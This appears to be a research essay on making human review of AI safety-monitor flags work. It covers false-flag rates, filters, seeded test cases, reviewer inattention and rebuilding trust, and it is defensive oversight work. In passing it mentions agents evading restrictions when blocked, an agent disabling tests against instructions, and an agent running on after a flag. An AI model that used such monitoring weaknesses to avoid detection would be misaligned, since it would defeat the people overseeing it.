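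Whether the filter is worth using depends on what reviewers would have done without it. If they would have read all 1,009 flags, the filter loses money. It saves about $49,000 in checks, but it discards an average of 0.9 true flags, which at $100,000 each costs the company about $90,000. However, few teams will carefully read 1,009 flags to find nine true ones. The filter is the better choice if reviewers would otherwise have left more than about 5% of the flags unread and they read everything it passes.

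The 2% figure has to come from a test on the monitor's own false flags, because a filter may do very well on ordinary harmless sessions and badly on the ones the monitor flagged, which are more confusing. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary sessions would leave only one of the 1,000 false flags if its errors were independent of the monitor's, but all 1,000 if the two always made the same errors.

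Two similar models are likely to fall somewhere in between. They may have been trained on much of the same text and given the same instructions and the same incomplete transcript. If the transcript doesn't show that an agent had permission to use a password, both models will probably flag the use as theft. If shared errors like this led the filter to pass half of the false flags, and it also discarded one true flag in ten, it would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.6%.

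Switching to a different model helps somewhat. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran one code-review program with three combinations of OpenAI and Anthropic models on 50 proposed code changes. Each combination found 48 of the 136 problems that experts had listed, but not the same 48. However, six of the listed problems were missed by all 20 review tools that the researchers track, so different products can share blind spots.

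Agreement between tools is also hard to interpret. In 41 cases, at least three families of tools flagged the same concern, which wasn't on the experts' list. Zhang and colleagues treat these as real problems that the experts overlooked. Some could instead be mistakes that the tools share, and a filter based on agreement would let all of those mistakes through.

Giving the filter new information may therefore help more than giving it a new model. The filter could look up what the agent had permission to do, or run the test that the agent says passed. Hauskrecht and colleagues' hospital software used a similar idea. It scored each treatment decision against the patient's condition beforehand and again against their condition a day later, then used the lower score. A decision that looked odd at first but made sense given newer results did not cause an alert. The delay would make this approach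 unsuitable for stopping an agent mid-task.

Some security teams have reported large gains from combining alerts before people see them. Uetz and colleagues cite one team whose "true positive rate", presumably the share of alerts that were true, rose from 7% to 33%. These organisations are reporting their own successes, and a higher share of true alerts doesn't show how many true ones the new rules removed.

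### Setting a standard for each category

A monitor's overall precision can hide large differences between categories of flag. Suppose that 800 of the 1,009 flags concern deleted files and that all 800 are false. Removing that category would raise precision from 0.9% to 4.3% without losing any true flags.

Google applied this kind of standard to its code analysers, which look for mistakes in programmers' work. In 2018 Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues described Tricorder, the system that shows the analysers' warnings to programmers. Each analyser had to keep its "effective false positives" below 10%, including any warning that programmers chose not to act on, even if it was technically correct. If programmers marked an analyser's warnings as not useful too often, the Tricorder team switched it off until its author had improved it.

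Few categories of AI safety flag could meet a 10% limit, because the problems are much rarer than coding mistakes. A deployer can instead set each category's minimum precision at the point where checking a flag breaks even. If a check costs $50, that minimum is 5% for careless progress reports that cost the company $1,000 each, and 0.05% for credential thefts that cost $100,000 each. But reviewers are unlikely to stay attentive through 2,000 flags for each real theft, so a category that barely meets such a low minimum needs a filter or a dedicated team.

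A good category can fail its standard through bad luck, just as a good monitor can start with a run of false flags. The monitor should therefore keep checking for a withdrawn category in the background, and someone should read a sample of what it finds, so that the category can return if it improves. Otherwise the company, like a reviewer who stops opening flags, won't find out if the flags become worth reading.

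Under Google's definition, the standard also depends on what people do with a warning, which is easy to record but hard to interpret. Recent studies of AI code review tools, which comment on proposed code changes, show how much programmers' responses vary. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 tools on GitHub, and *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a figure for AutoCommenter, which Google uses to enforce its coding guidelines. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a one-week trial of a tool that looks for security flaws.

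| Source | What counted as a response | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A valid comment led to a code change | 0.9–19.2% (60% for human comments) |
| *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* | Comment resolved | About 40% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 55% (Codex) to 73% (Copilot) |
| *iCodeReviewer* | Programmers accepted the comment | Over 70% |
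| Zhang and colleagues | A later action addressed the comment, in changes where a person was active afterwards | 66–76% for the five most precise tools |

Better tools may explain part of the spread, but the definitions differ too much for a comparison. The figures in the last row leave out the many cases in which nobody reacted. Zhang and colleagues found no human activity after the AI review in more than half of 518,000 accepted code changes, and they could not tell whether people had found those reviews unhelpful or never looked at them. An AI monitor's measured precision could mislead in the same way if the deployer calculated it only from the flags that reviewers chose to open. Most of the researchers in Zhang's study work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for firms whose tools the benchmark ranks.

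Marking a comment as resolved doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem either. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) tested a simple rule that treats a comment as resolved once the code it refers to has changed. In artificial code histories, the rule wrongly counted the comment as resolved in 73% of the cases where the problem remained. This doesn't show how often the error happens in real projects, but it is a good reason to ask reviewers what they found, not just whether they closed the flag.

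A comment can be right even if nobody marks it as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the programmer had accepted the comment anyway. Only 67 concerned incorrect suggestions, while in 112 the programmer had written the code that way on purpose, often for reasons that weren't visible to the tool. More project information might have prevented many of those comments. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers likewise reported that AI feedback could be wrong because the tool lacked unwritten knowledge of the project.

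Presentation is also linked to how people respond. Cynthia and colleagues found that a comment was more likely to be useful, by their measure, if it included a code change, and less likely if it was long. Sun and colleagues had similar results for short comments with code, and found that programmers acted more often on reviews they had requested. In the developer survey, 53% complained that AI comments were wordy or complicated, and 39% that there were too many. The two studies' results are correlations, and short comments may simply describe easier problems. Still, the findings are consistent with using brief flags that show a specific action.

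If a deployer withdraws categories of flags because reviewers rarely act on them, the remaining categories may be the easiest to deal with. An untidy file takes a minute to fix, while a flag for possible sabotage may lead to an hour of reading and no clear verdict. Before withdrawing a serious category, the deployer should give someone enough time to examine a sample of its flags, including dismissed ones.

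### Keeping unproven categories out of the main inbox

A new category of flag has no track record, and its early mistakes can make reviewers doubt the flags they already trust. Experiments in which distrust spread from one aid to another suggest this risk. The deployer can avoid it by first running the category without showing reviewers the results, then sending its flags to a few reviewers who have agreed to test it. These flags should arrive separately from the established ones, under a name that makes clear they are experimental.

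The deployer should decide in advance how precise the category must be before its flags go to the main inbox. For a 20% standard, at least 16 of the first 50 flags would have to be true to give 95% confidence that the category's precision exceeds 20%. If real problems are rare, collecting that many true flags could take months.

The experimental channel might go unread. In the earlier example, two monitors shared an inbox, one with 9 true flags out of 1,009 and the other with 20 out of 50. Moving the noisy monitor to its own channel would raise the inbox's precision from 2.7% to 40%, but would also remove 9 of the 29 true flags. If no one had time set aside for the new channel, reviewers would in effect miss those nine problems. The deployer could instead filter the noisy monitor's flags and send those that pass to the shared inbox. Reviewers would then see about 78 flags, 28 of them true,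 a precision of 36%.

### When to block instead of flag

Some actions cause damage before anyone can read a flag. If an agent is about to delete a database or send credentials outside the company, software can block the action and then ask a person whether to allow it. Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response when people can't check an alarm and its precision is above 0.5, because most people in their experiment responded to nearly all such alarms anyway. When misses are much worse than false alarms, automatic blocking can make sense at far lower precision.

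In the million-session example, blocking on every flag would save money if each needless pause cost $200, as assumed earlier. But that depends on the interruption being cheap and reversible. If each false alarm stopped a week-long training run and cost $5,000, the 1,000 false alarms would cost $5 million, far more than the $900,000 the company could save by stopping nine real problems in time.

Blocking still requires a reviewer to decide whether a stopped agent may continue. If 99 of every 100 blocked actions are harmless, the reviewer may start approving them without checking them, and the block then protects no better than an ignored flag. People waiting for their agents will also press for exemptions. Holding only the suspicious action while the agent continues the rest of its task would reduce this pressure.

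Blocking an action also alerts the agent. If the agent is trying to get around its restrictions, it may then look for another way, whereas a flag can go to a reviewer without the agent finding out. Blocking is therefore best suited to a short list of actions that are hard to undo, easy to recognise and rarely needed in ordinary work. For other actions, a flag that a reviewer can check quickly usually has fewer drawbacks.

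## Testing whether reviewers still respond to true flags

Reviewers may stop reading even well-designed flags, and their dismissal rate won't show it. If 5% of flags are true, careful reviewers will dismiss 95% of them. Reviewers who escalate a random one in twenty without reading any will also dismiss 95%, but they will miss nearly all the real problems.

A deployer needs to know what share of true flags reviewers escalate. To detect source discounting, the deployer also has to compare that share across sources whose flags contain equally good evidence.

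### What ordinary records can show

A log of reviewers' actions is the easiest evidence to collect. It should record how long each flag waits, how long the reviewer spends on it, and whether she closes it without opening it. Closing flags unopened is the clearest sign that a reviewer is dismissing them on sight. A short reading time is weaker evidence, because an experienced reviewer may recognise a familiar false flag in seconds.

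Changes over time can be more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It proposes these checks for people who approve agents' actions, but someone who dismisses flags could show the same signs. Nobody has yet established how well these signs predict missed problems.

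The log should also record when someone acts on a flag. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours.

None of these records shows whether a dismissal was correct. To find out, a deployer can have a second reviewer check a random sample of dismissed flags, mixed with some escalated ones so that she can't assume they were all harmless. She shouldn't know the first verdict or which monitor sent each flag.

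Re-review works poorly when true flags are very rare. Suppose reviewers in the million-session example dismiss all 1,000 false flags and 4 of the 9 true ones. Checking a random 100 of the dismissed flags would take 25 hours, and about two thirds of samples that size would contain none of the four mistakes. Re-review works much better for the credential monitor described earlier, which raises 50 flags, 20 of them true. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10 of those 20, along with all 30 false flags, a random sample of ten dismissals would include at least one mistake 96% of the time.

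### Showing the same flag under different names

Reviewers may escalate fewer true flags from one monitor because its flags are harder to judge. To rule this out, a deployer can show reviewers identical flags under different monitors' names.

The deployer collects true and false flags whose correct verdict is already known. Half the reviewers see a given flag under the noisy monitor's name, and half see it under the precise monitor's name. The two halves swap names for the next flag, so each reviewer sees both names equally often without seeing any flag twice. If reviewers escalate 80% of the true flags under one name and 60% under the other, the difference must come from the name or from chance. Ten reviewers judging 16 true flags each, mixed with false ones, could provide enough responses to detect a gap of that size.

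Reviewers can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same transcript depending on which monitor flagged it, because a monitor's record is relevant when the evidence is weak. Suppose 0.9% of one monitor's flags are correct and 40% of another's are, and the transcript contains evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the problem is real. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a real problem is then about 8% for the first monitor and 87% for the second. If the evidence were 10,000 times as likely to appear with a real problem, the chance would be about 99% or higher for both. A deployer should therefore test reviewers with clear-cut cases, such as an agent that disables a test immediately after its user tells it not to. A reviewer who reads such a transcript and still reaches a different verdict because of the monitor's name is ignoring good evidence.

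If the monitor's name affects only which flags reviewers open, the reviewers may be using limited time sensibly, but the deployer still learns that true flags from one monitor are going unread.

The deployer shouldn't put false names on live flags, because a reviewer might then ignore a real problem. It is also better to warn reviewers that some names will be wrong during the test. The warning may make them pay less attention to names, which would make the effect look smaller, but reviewers who weren't warned and later found out would have a new reason to distrust their employer.

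### Seeded cases in airport screening

True flags are often too rare to test reviewers with, so a deployer may have to create some. The deployer can place a case it knows to be a real problem, called a seeded case, among ordinary flags to see whether reviewers catch it. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues note that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows.

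Airports test security screeners with a method called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-rays of passengers' bags, the system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of the X-rays. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. According to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, the system then tells her that she found or missed a projected image, or that the item she reported was not a projected one.

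Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners find real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item, after allowing for differences in difficulty and equipment.

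The projection scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how many real items screeners would find. Screeners did better on projected images than in covert tests. Their projection scores also rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from seeing the same images again.

Comparing individual screeners also took many tests. In the first half-year, each screener needed 93 projected images for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.9 required 357 images. By the last half-year, these numbers had doubled to 189 and 728 because most screeners were scoring so highly. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

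For an AI monitor, the deployer must choose where to insert the seeded case. Putting a staged transcript among ordinary sessions tests the monitor, any filter and the reviewers together, while placing a finished flag directly in the inbox tests the reviewers alone. If 72% of staged problems reach reviewers, as in the earlier example of a monitor with a filter, and reviewers escalate 70% of those, the whole system catches about 50%. The deployer needs a separate result for each stage to know what to repair.

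### How many seeded cases a test needs

Suppose a deployer seeds the inbox with 20 true flags over several weeks and reviewers escalate 14 of them. The escalation rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Reviewers might be missing anywhere from about one in seven true flags to about half of them.

The next table shows how the interval narrows if reviewers continue to escalate 70%.

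| Seeded true flags | Escalated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48–85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63–76% |
| 320 | 224 | 65–75% |

Twenty seeded flags are enough to detect a large failure. Suppose the deployer expects reviewers to escalate 90% of true flags and investigates if they escalate 15 or fewer out of 20. Reviewers who still escalate 90% would trigger an unnecessary investigation about 4% of the time. The test would almost certainly detect a fall to 50%. It would detect a fall to 70% about three times in four, but a fall to 80% only 37% of the time. Detecting a fall to 80% four times in five takes about 90 seeded flags.

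A small team may need a long time to collect that many. At Anthropic's pace of about 50 flagged transcripts a week, a deployer that seeded 4%, the top of the usual range at airports, would show reviewers two seeded flags a week. A 20-case test would take ten weeks, and a 90-case test would take most of a year. Seeding more heavily is quicker but makes the queue less realistic. In the million-session example, adding 20 true flags to the 1,009 would triple the queue's precision, from 0.9% to 2.8%.

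The team's average can also hide one person's behaviour. Five reviewers with four seeded flags each could escalate 14 of the 20 if three escalated all of theirs, one escalated two and one escalated none. The last reviewer's result is a reason to talk to them, but four cases are too few to justify a penalty.

### Missing rare problems without distrust

A low score doesn't prove that reviewers distrust the monitor. People also miss things because they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in images, with no alarms to mislead them. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. For a reviewer, the comparable figure is the monitor's precision, which at 0.9% is close to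 the 1% in Wolfe's experiment.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The average effect was very large, but effects were stronger in smaller studies, so the average may be an overestimate.

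The effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. A searcher who is repeatedly told she was right to report nothing is constantly reminded that targets are rare. Reviewers need feedback to learn a monitor's precision, but this finding complicates the case for giving them more. A deployer might report the monitor's record weekly and give immediate feedback only for missed true flags, but Caruso and colleagues found too little research on delayed summaries to say whether they avoid the problem.

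Boredom may explain much of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. This finding relies on people's own reports. Its size also may not carry over to AI monitoring, because searching for a letter takes seconds, whereas a reviewer may spend fifteen minutes on a transcript. Still, long runs of harmless transcripts are probably at least as dull.

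People give up searching sooner when targets are rare, so reading times won't separate this effect from distrust of the monitor. A deployer can separate them by changing the monitor's name while keeping the share of true flags fixed, and then changing the share while keeping the name fixed.

| Test result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviewers escalate fewer true flags under one monitor's name, with identical evidence | Source discounting |
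| They miss as many under every name, but fewer after the deployer seeds more true flags | Low-prevalence effect |
| They miss as many under every name, however many the deployer seeds | Difficult flags, lack of time or distrust of all the monitors |

The explanations can overlap. A reviewer who has learned that one monitor is rarely right may expect so little from it that her attention drifts whenever she sees its name. This still counts as source discounting, even if she would say she trusts the monitor.

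Seeding may also reduce the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered extra targets through a search task and told people afterwards where each one had been. In one experiment, people found 76% of the ordinary rare targets when extra targets were added and 68% when they weren't. But the benefit depended on how similar the added targets were to the ordinary ones. When people searched for both Ts and Os and every added target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. If a deployer seeds only stolen credentials, reviewers may get better at spotting those and still miss sabotage.

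A deployer should seed flags mainly to measure reviewers and not rely on them to improve detection, because evidence of improvement is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

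### How tests go wrong

Reviewers may recognise the seeded cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% of those projected onto bags.

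Seeded flags that reviewers recognise as tests can badly inflate the score. If reviewers recognise a third of the seeded flags and escalate all of those, an overall escalation rate of 70% means they escalated only 55% of the rest. The deployer can make seeded flags more realistic by adapting past incidents or by inserting one harmful action into a real transcript. After the test, the deployer can ask reviewers to pick out the seeded flags from a mix of seeded and real ones. If they do much better than chance, the score is too high. The deployer should retire each case after use, because reviewers talk to each other.

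Worse, reviewers may dismiss real flags as tests. The more alarming a flag is, the more it may look staged, especially at a company whose staff often provoke bad behaviour on purpose. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that many of the moderate alerts from OpenAI's internal monitor came from such exercises. Reviewers should therefore have to escalate a suspected test as they would a real problem. A few people outside the review team can keep the list of seeded cases and stop the response to one before anyone shuts down a system.

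Telling reviewers that a flag wasn't a test can mislead them too. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see threats as projected images may assume a bag is safe once they're told that no image was added. The deployer of an AI monitor could wait until an investigation is finished before revealing whether the flag was a test.

Finally, reviewers who know that someone is counting their misses may escalate everything. They would score 20 out of 20, but investigators would receive every flag the monitor raised. The airport data would not have exposed this, because the system Buser and colleagues studied did not record false alarms separately. A deployer should include known false flags in the test and report how many of them the reviewers escalated. Escalating 18 of 20 true flags and 5 of 100 false ones is a good result. If reviewers escalate all 20 true flags but also 90 of the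 false ones, they are barely telling the two apart.

Rewards and penalties make this behaviour more likely. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose projection scores fall below a set level, and some airports pay or penalise staff according to their scores. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people tend to aim for the score and neglect what it was supposed to measure. Reporting results for the whole team reduces both problems. It makes a single inattentive reviewer harder to find, but a test of 20 cases could rarely identify that person with confidence anyway.

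### Whether AI companies have tested their reviewers

No AI developer or evaluator appears to have published a test of whether its human reviewers catch planted true flags, or whether their responses depend on the monitor's name. Pistillo and colleagues, of the evaluation company Apollo Research, reported in November 2026 that they knew of no published test of the people who review AI monitors' flags. Apollo has inserted failures into real agent transcripts to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this did not test human reviewers. Anthropic says it has not evaluated its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

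*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested whether people could spot cases in which a face recognition algorithm had wrongly matched two faces. With the algorithms at their strictest setting, untrained reviewers spotted about 80% of the false matches. This result is only partly comparable to a seeded test, which measures whether people accept a machine's correct warnings. But the reviewers' success varied significantly between algorithms of similar accuracy, so a company that replaces its monitor should test its reviewers again, even if the new monitor has the same hit rate and false positive rate.

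## Regaining reviewers' trust after a monitor improves

Suppose reviewers have stopped opening a monitor's flags, so the deployer replaces the monitor with a much better version. Ignoring the old version may have been reasonable, but reviewers who ignore the new one will miss real problems. They won't discover the improvement unless they open some of its flags. Curl's maintainers had never stopped reading AI-written reports, so they noticed when the reports improved.

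### How trust changes when reliability changes

Researchers at Dalhousie University published two experiments on this question in the journal *Human Factors* in 2024. In the first, 98 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the colours were split 51 to 49 and each image disappeared after 1.2 seconds. An automated aid recommended an answer before each image. For 53 people, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, increasing by ten percentage points every 50 trials. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 every ten trials. They knew that the aid's accuracy might vary, but they never learned which answers were right.

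People whose aid got worse lost trust after a delay. People whose aid improved also lost trust, and they didn't regain it even when the aid was perfect. The team's own summary, Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation*, calls this result unexpected. The accuracy of people whose aid improved did rise, so they were probably following its advice at least some of the time.

In the second experiment, 49 people used an aid whose accuracy rose from 70% to 100% by the fourth block of 50 trials. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that people should start using an automated aid only once it is about 70% reliable. A deployer can't use this figure as a precision target, because an aid that is right half the time about a choice between two colours is no better than a coin toss, while a monitor with 5% precision can be very informative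 if real problems are rare.

Two later experiments used the same colour task and the same changes in reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people answered before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or got worse. But when people disagreed with the aid, they became slightly more likely over time to switch to its answer if it was improving, and slightly less likely if it was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

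In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Trust still didn't follow the aid's reliability. People whose aid started out perfect and fell to 50% reliability trusted it more throughout than people whose aid started at 50% and became perfect.

Trust fell or stayed flat, depending on the experiment, as the aid improved from 50% to 100%. People's behaviour adapted better than their ratings did. A deployer should therefore judge a relaunch mainly by which flags reviewers open and escalate, because reviewers may say they distrust a monitor while making good use of it. But reviewers who close flags unread don't get the same chance to adapt as the participants, who saw the aid's advice on every trial whether they wanted it or not.

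Mistakes also affect trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found this in 75 people who made 40 memory judgements with the help of an automated adviser. If each false flag lowered a reviewer's trust by two points and each true flag raised it by one (invented numbers), her trust would rise only if more than two thirds of flags were true. A monitor whose precision had improved from 5% to 50% would still lose her trust, though more slowly. Real reviewers may regain trust more easily, since a true flag from a monitor they had given up on could pleasantly surprise them.

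Trust can recover quickly after a short run of failures. *How Can I Trust You?* reports a driving experiment with 20 people in which trust dropped after the automation failed but was rising again ten seconds after the end of a second failure. A reviewer may have seen hundreds of failures, far more than these drivers had.

Changes in trust may also depend on which cases people see. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study in which clinicians rated AI advice on 21 invented patients. Trust declined over one set of cases and stayed fairly stable over another. The clinicians also gave wrong advice lower ratings before anyone told them it was wrong. Reviewers might likewise recognise better flags from their content, but only if they open them.

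### Keeping a separate record for each version

A reviewer's experience with the old version can lead her to underestimate the new one. Suppose she has checked 100 flags from the old version, of which 5 were true, and half of the new version's flags are true. If she thinks of both versions as one monitor, the share of true flags among all those she has checked will be about (5 + 0.5*n*) ÷ (100 + *n*) after *n* new flags.

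| New flags checked | New flags raised, if she opens one in ten | Combined record | New version's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | None yet |
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 5 of 10 |
| 20 | 200 | 12.5% | 10 of 20 |
| 40 | 400 | 18% | 20 of 40 |
| 80 | 800 | 25% | 40 of 80 |

The reviewer has to check 80 new flags before the combined precision of the old and new flags she has checked reaches 25%, half the new version's true precision of 50%. If she opens only one flag in ten, the monitor must raise 800 flags, which takes 16 weeks at 50 a week. If she had already checked 1,000 old flags, 50 of them true, she would need to check 800 new ones, which would take about three years at the same rates.

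With a separate record, she could see the difference after about ten checks. If five of the ten flags were true, that would be strong evidence of an improvement, because a monitor with 5% precision would produce five or more true flags in ten less than once in 10,000 tries. Her estimate of the new version's precision would still be rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 76%.

Separate records help only if reviewers judge the flags correctly. After a relaunch, someone else should therefore recheck some of her dismissals.

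Starting a new record can also mislead reviewers. A new version number may mark only a trivial change, such as a reworded explanation, and then the old record is still the best guide. Frequent resets give a bad monitor many chances to look good by luck. A version with 5% precision has about a 9% chance of producing at least two true flags in its first ten. If a company released twelve such versions in a year and started a new record each time, the chance that at least one would show a precision of 20% or more in its first ten flags would be about 66%.

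To decide whether it's fair to reset a monitor's record, the deployer can run the new version on sessions that the old one flagged and reviewers have already judged. If the new version raises most of the same false flags, it should keep the old version's record. The deployer should use sessions that the developers didn't see while fixing the monitor. It should also run the new version on fresh traffic, where the monitor may make new mistakes.

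The deployer needs to know how the monitor's precision improved, because a stricter threshold can raise precision but also make the monitor miss more problems. In that case, reviewers should trust the new version's flags more, but the deployer should worry more about what it doesn't flag.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Psychologists have tested several kinds of messages for restoring trust, mostly after a person or robot has made one or a few mistakes. They usually measure how much trust people report. Few of these experiments resemble a monitor that has raised hundreds of false flags, so they are more useful for comparing messages than for predicting whether reviewers will start opening flags again.

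Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared how well apology and denial restore trust in someone accused of wrongdoing. Participants watched videos of job candidates whose references had accused them of filing an incorrect tax return, through either incompetence or dishonesty. Apologising restored more trust when the accusation was incompetence, and denial restored more when it was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain that people may excuse one incompetent act as an anomaly but see one dishonest act as proof of bad character. Denial did worse if evidence of guilt appeared later.

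A false flag looks like a failure of competence, and reviewers can usually confirm the mistake from the transcript, so denying it is a poor choice for a monitor. But an apology works less well when reviewers can't see the mistake as an exception. If 95 of 100 flags have been false, they have good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

*Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) reports an experiment with a much longer series of failures. Seventy-four students dispatched taxis with an automated assistant that failed 80 times in 400 trials. After each failure, the assistant displayed an apology to some students and a denial to others. Students who received apologies trusted it more when its failures looked like incompetence than when they looked like a lack of integrity. Among students who received denials, the type of failure made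 no significant difference to their trust. Every student received one or the other, so the experiment can't show whether an apology was better than silence.

Quinn also describes two earlier studies. Ewart de Visser and colleagues reported in 2016 that apologies raised trust in automated advisers, whether the advisers looked like machines or people. In 2015, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested apologies and promises from a simulated robot that guided people to a destination. These affected whether people followed the robot, but only when the messages came just before the next decision to follow it. This suggests that a notice about a monitor's new version should appear beside its flags, where reviewers decide whether to open them, as well as in an email.

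People find repeated failures harder to forgive. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) summarises an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy. The researchers advise making sure that a robot has mastered a task before trying to repair trust in it.

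In an online study, *Robot Broken Promise?*, people lost more trust in a robot that made a promise and then broke it than in one that gave a general apology. If a company promises that its monitor has stopped raising false flags, but the new version has 50% precision, about half of its flags will break that promise. The company could instead tell reviewers to expect that many false flags.

The results of these experiments vary widely. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert that found no consistent effects in research on robots. They later combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants, comparing each repair method with no repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that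 it's not practically meaningful". So a deployer who has time for only one should remove another type of false flag rather than write a good apology.

An explanation can also reveal a decision that reviewers dislike. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a partner in a simulated mission led people into a hazard. People regained their belief in its ability, goodwill and integrity when it explained that it had failed to detect the threat, but only their belief in its ability when it explained that it had knowingly taken a risky route to save time. Many of a monitor's false flags result from a deliberately chosen threshold. Reviewers who hear that the company expected 95 false flags in every 100 may accept that the monitor works as designed but still resent the company for wasting their time.

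The company may be able to regain some goodwill by compensating reviewers for that wasted time. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after a robot had behaved immorally or performed badly and, judging by its title, favored compensation. In a related experiment, *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did. The company could lower reviewers' quotas or give them extra time for the new version's flags, though nobody appears to have tested this with a monitor.

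### Apologies from language models

A language model monitor could write its own apology for each false alarm. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots, and people generally preferred the explanatory ones. When the chatbot had invented facts, however, they disagreed about which apology was appropriate. The experiment measured which apology people liked after a single mistake, so it provides little evidence about whether they would believe the chatbot next time.

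An apology from a language model also may not mean its behaviour will change. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had language model agents play a game in which they could cooperate or take advantage of each other, then apologise and pay compensation. In two trials, a Mistral model wrote the same sentence of regret but paid the other agent nothing in one and three units in the other. Some models often cooperated in the round after they paid, but neither apologies nor payments reliably predicted better behaviour across models. The paper recommends judging attempts at repair by what an agent does afterwards.

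This experiment didn't measure human trust, but it is a reason to have a person announce a monitor's improvement and be responsible for it. Reviewers would probably tire of apologies attached to every false flag, and reading them would take time.

### Showing accuracy and giving reviewers some control

Accuracy appears to affect trust more than any message from a monitor or its owner. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues of 69 studies with 7,769 participants, in which a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust in it. But the analysis covered the causes of trust in general and didn't test how to regain it. In the Dalhousie experiments, good performance alone didn't restore stated trust after a poor start.

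People need to be able to see that a monitor is accurate. A deployer could show reviewers a few real problems that the new version caught and the old one missed, along with the new version's full record. Without the full record, a few impressive examples could make a poor monitor look good.

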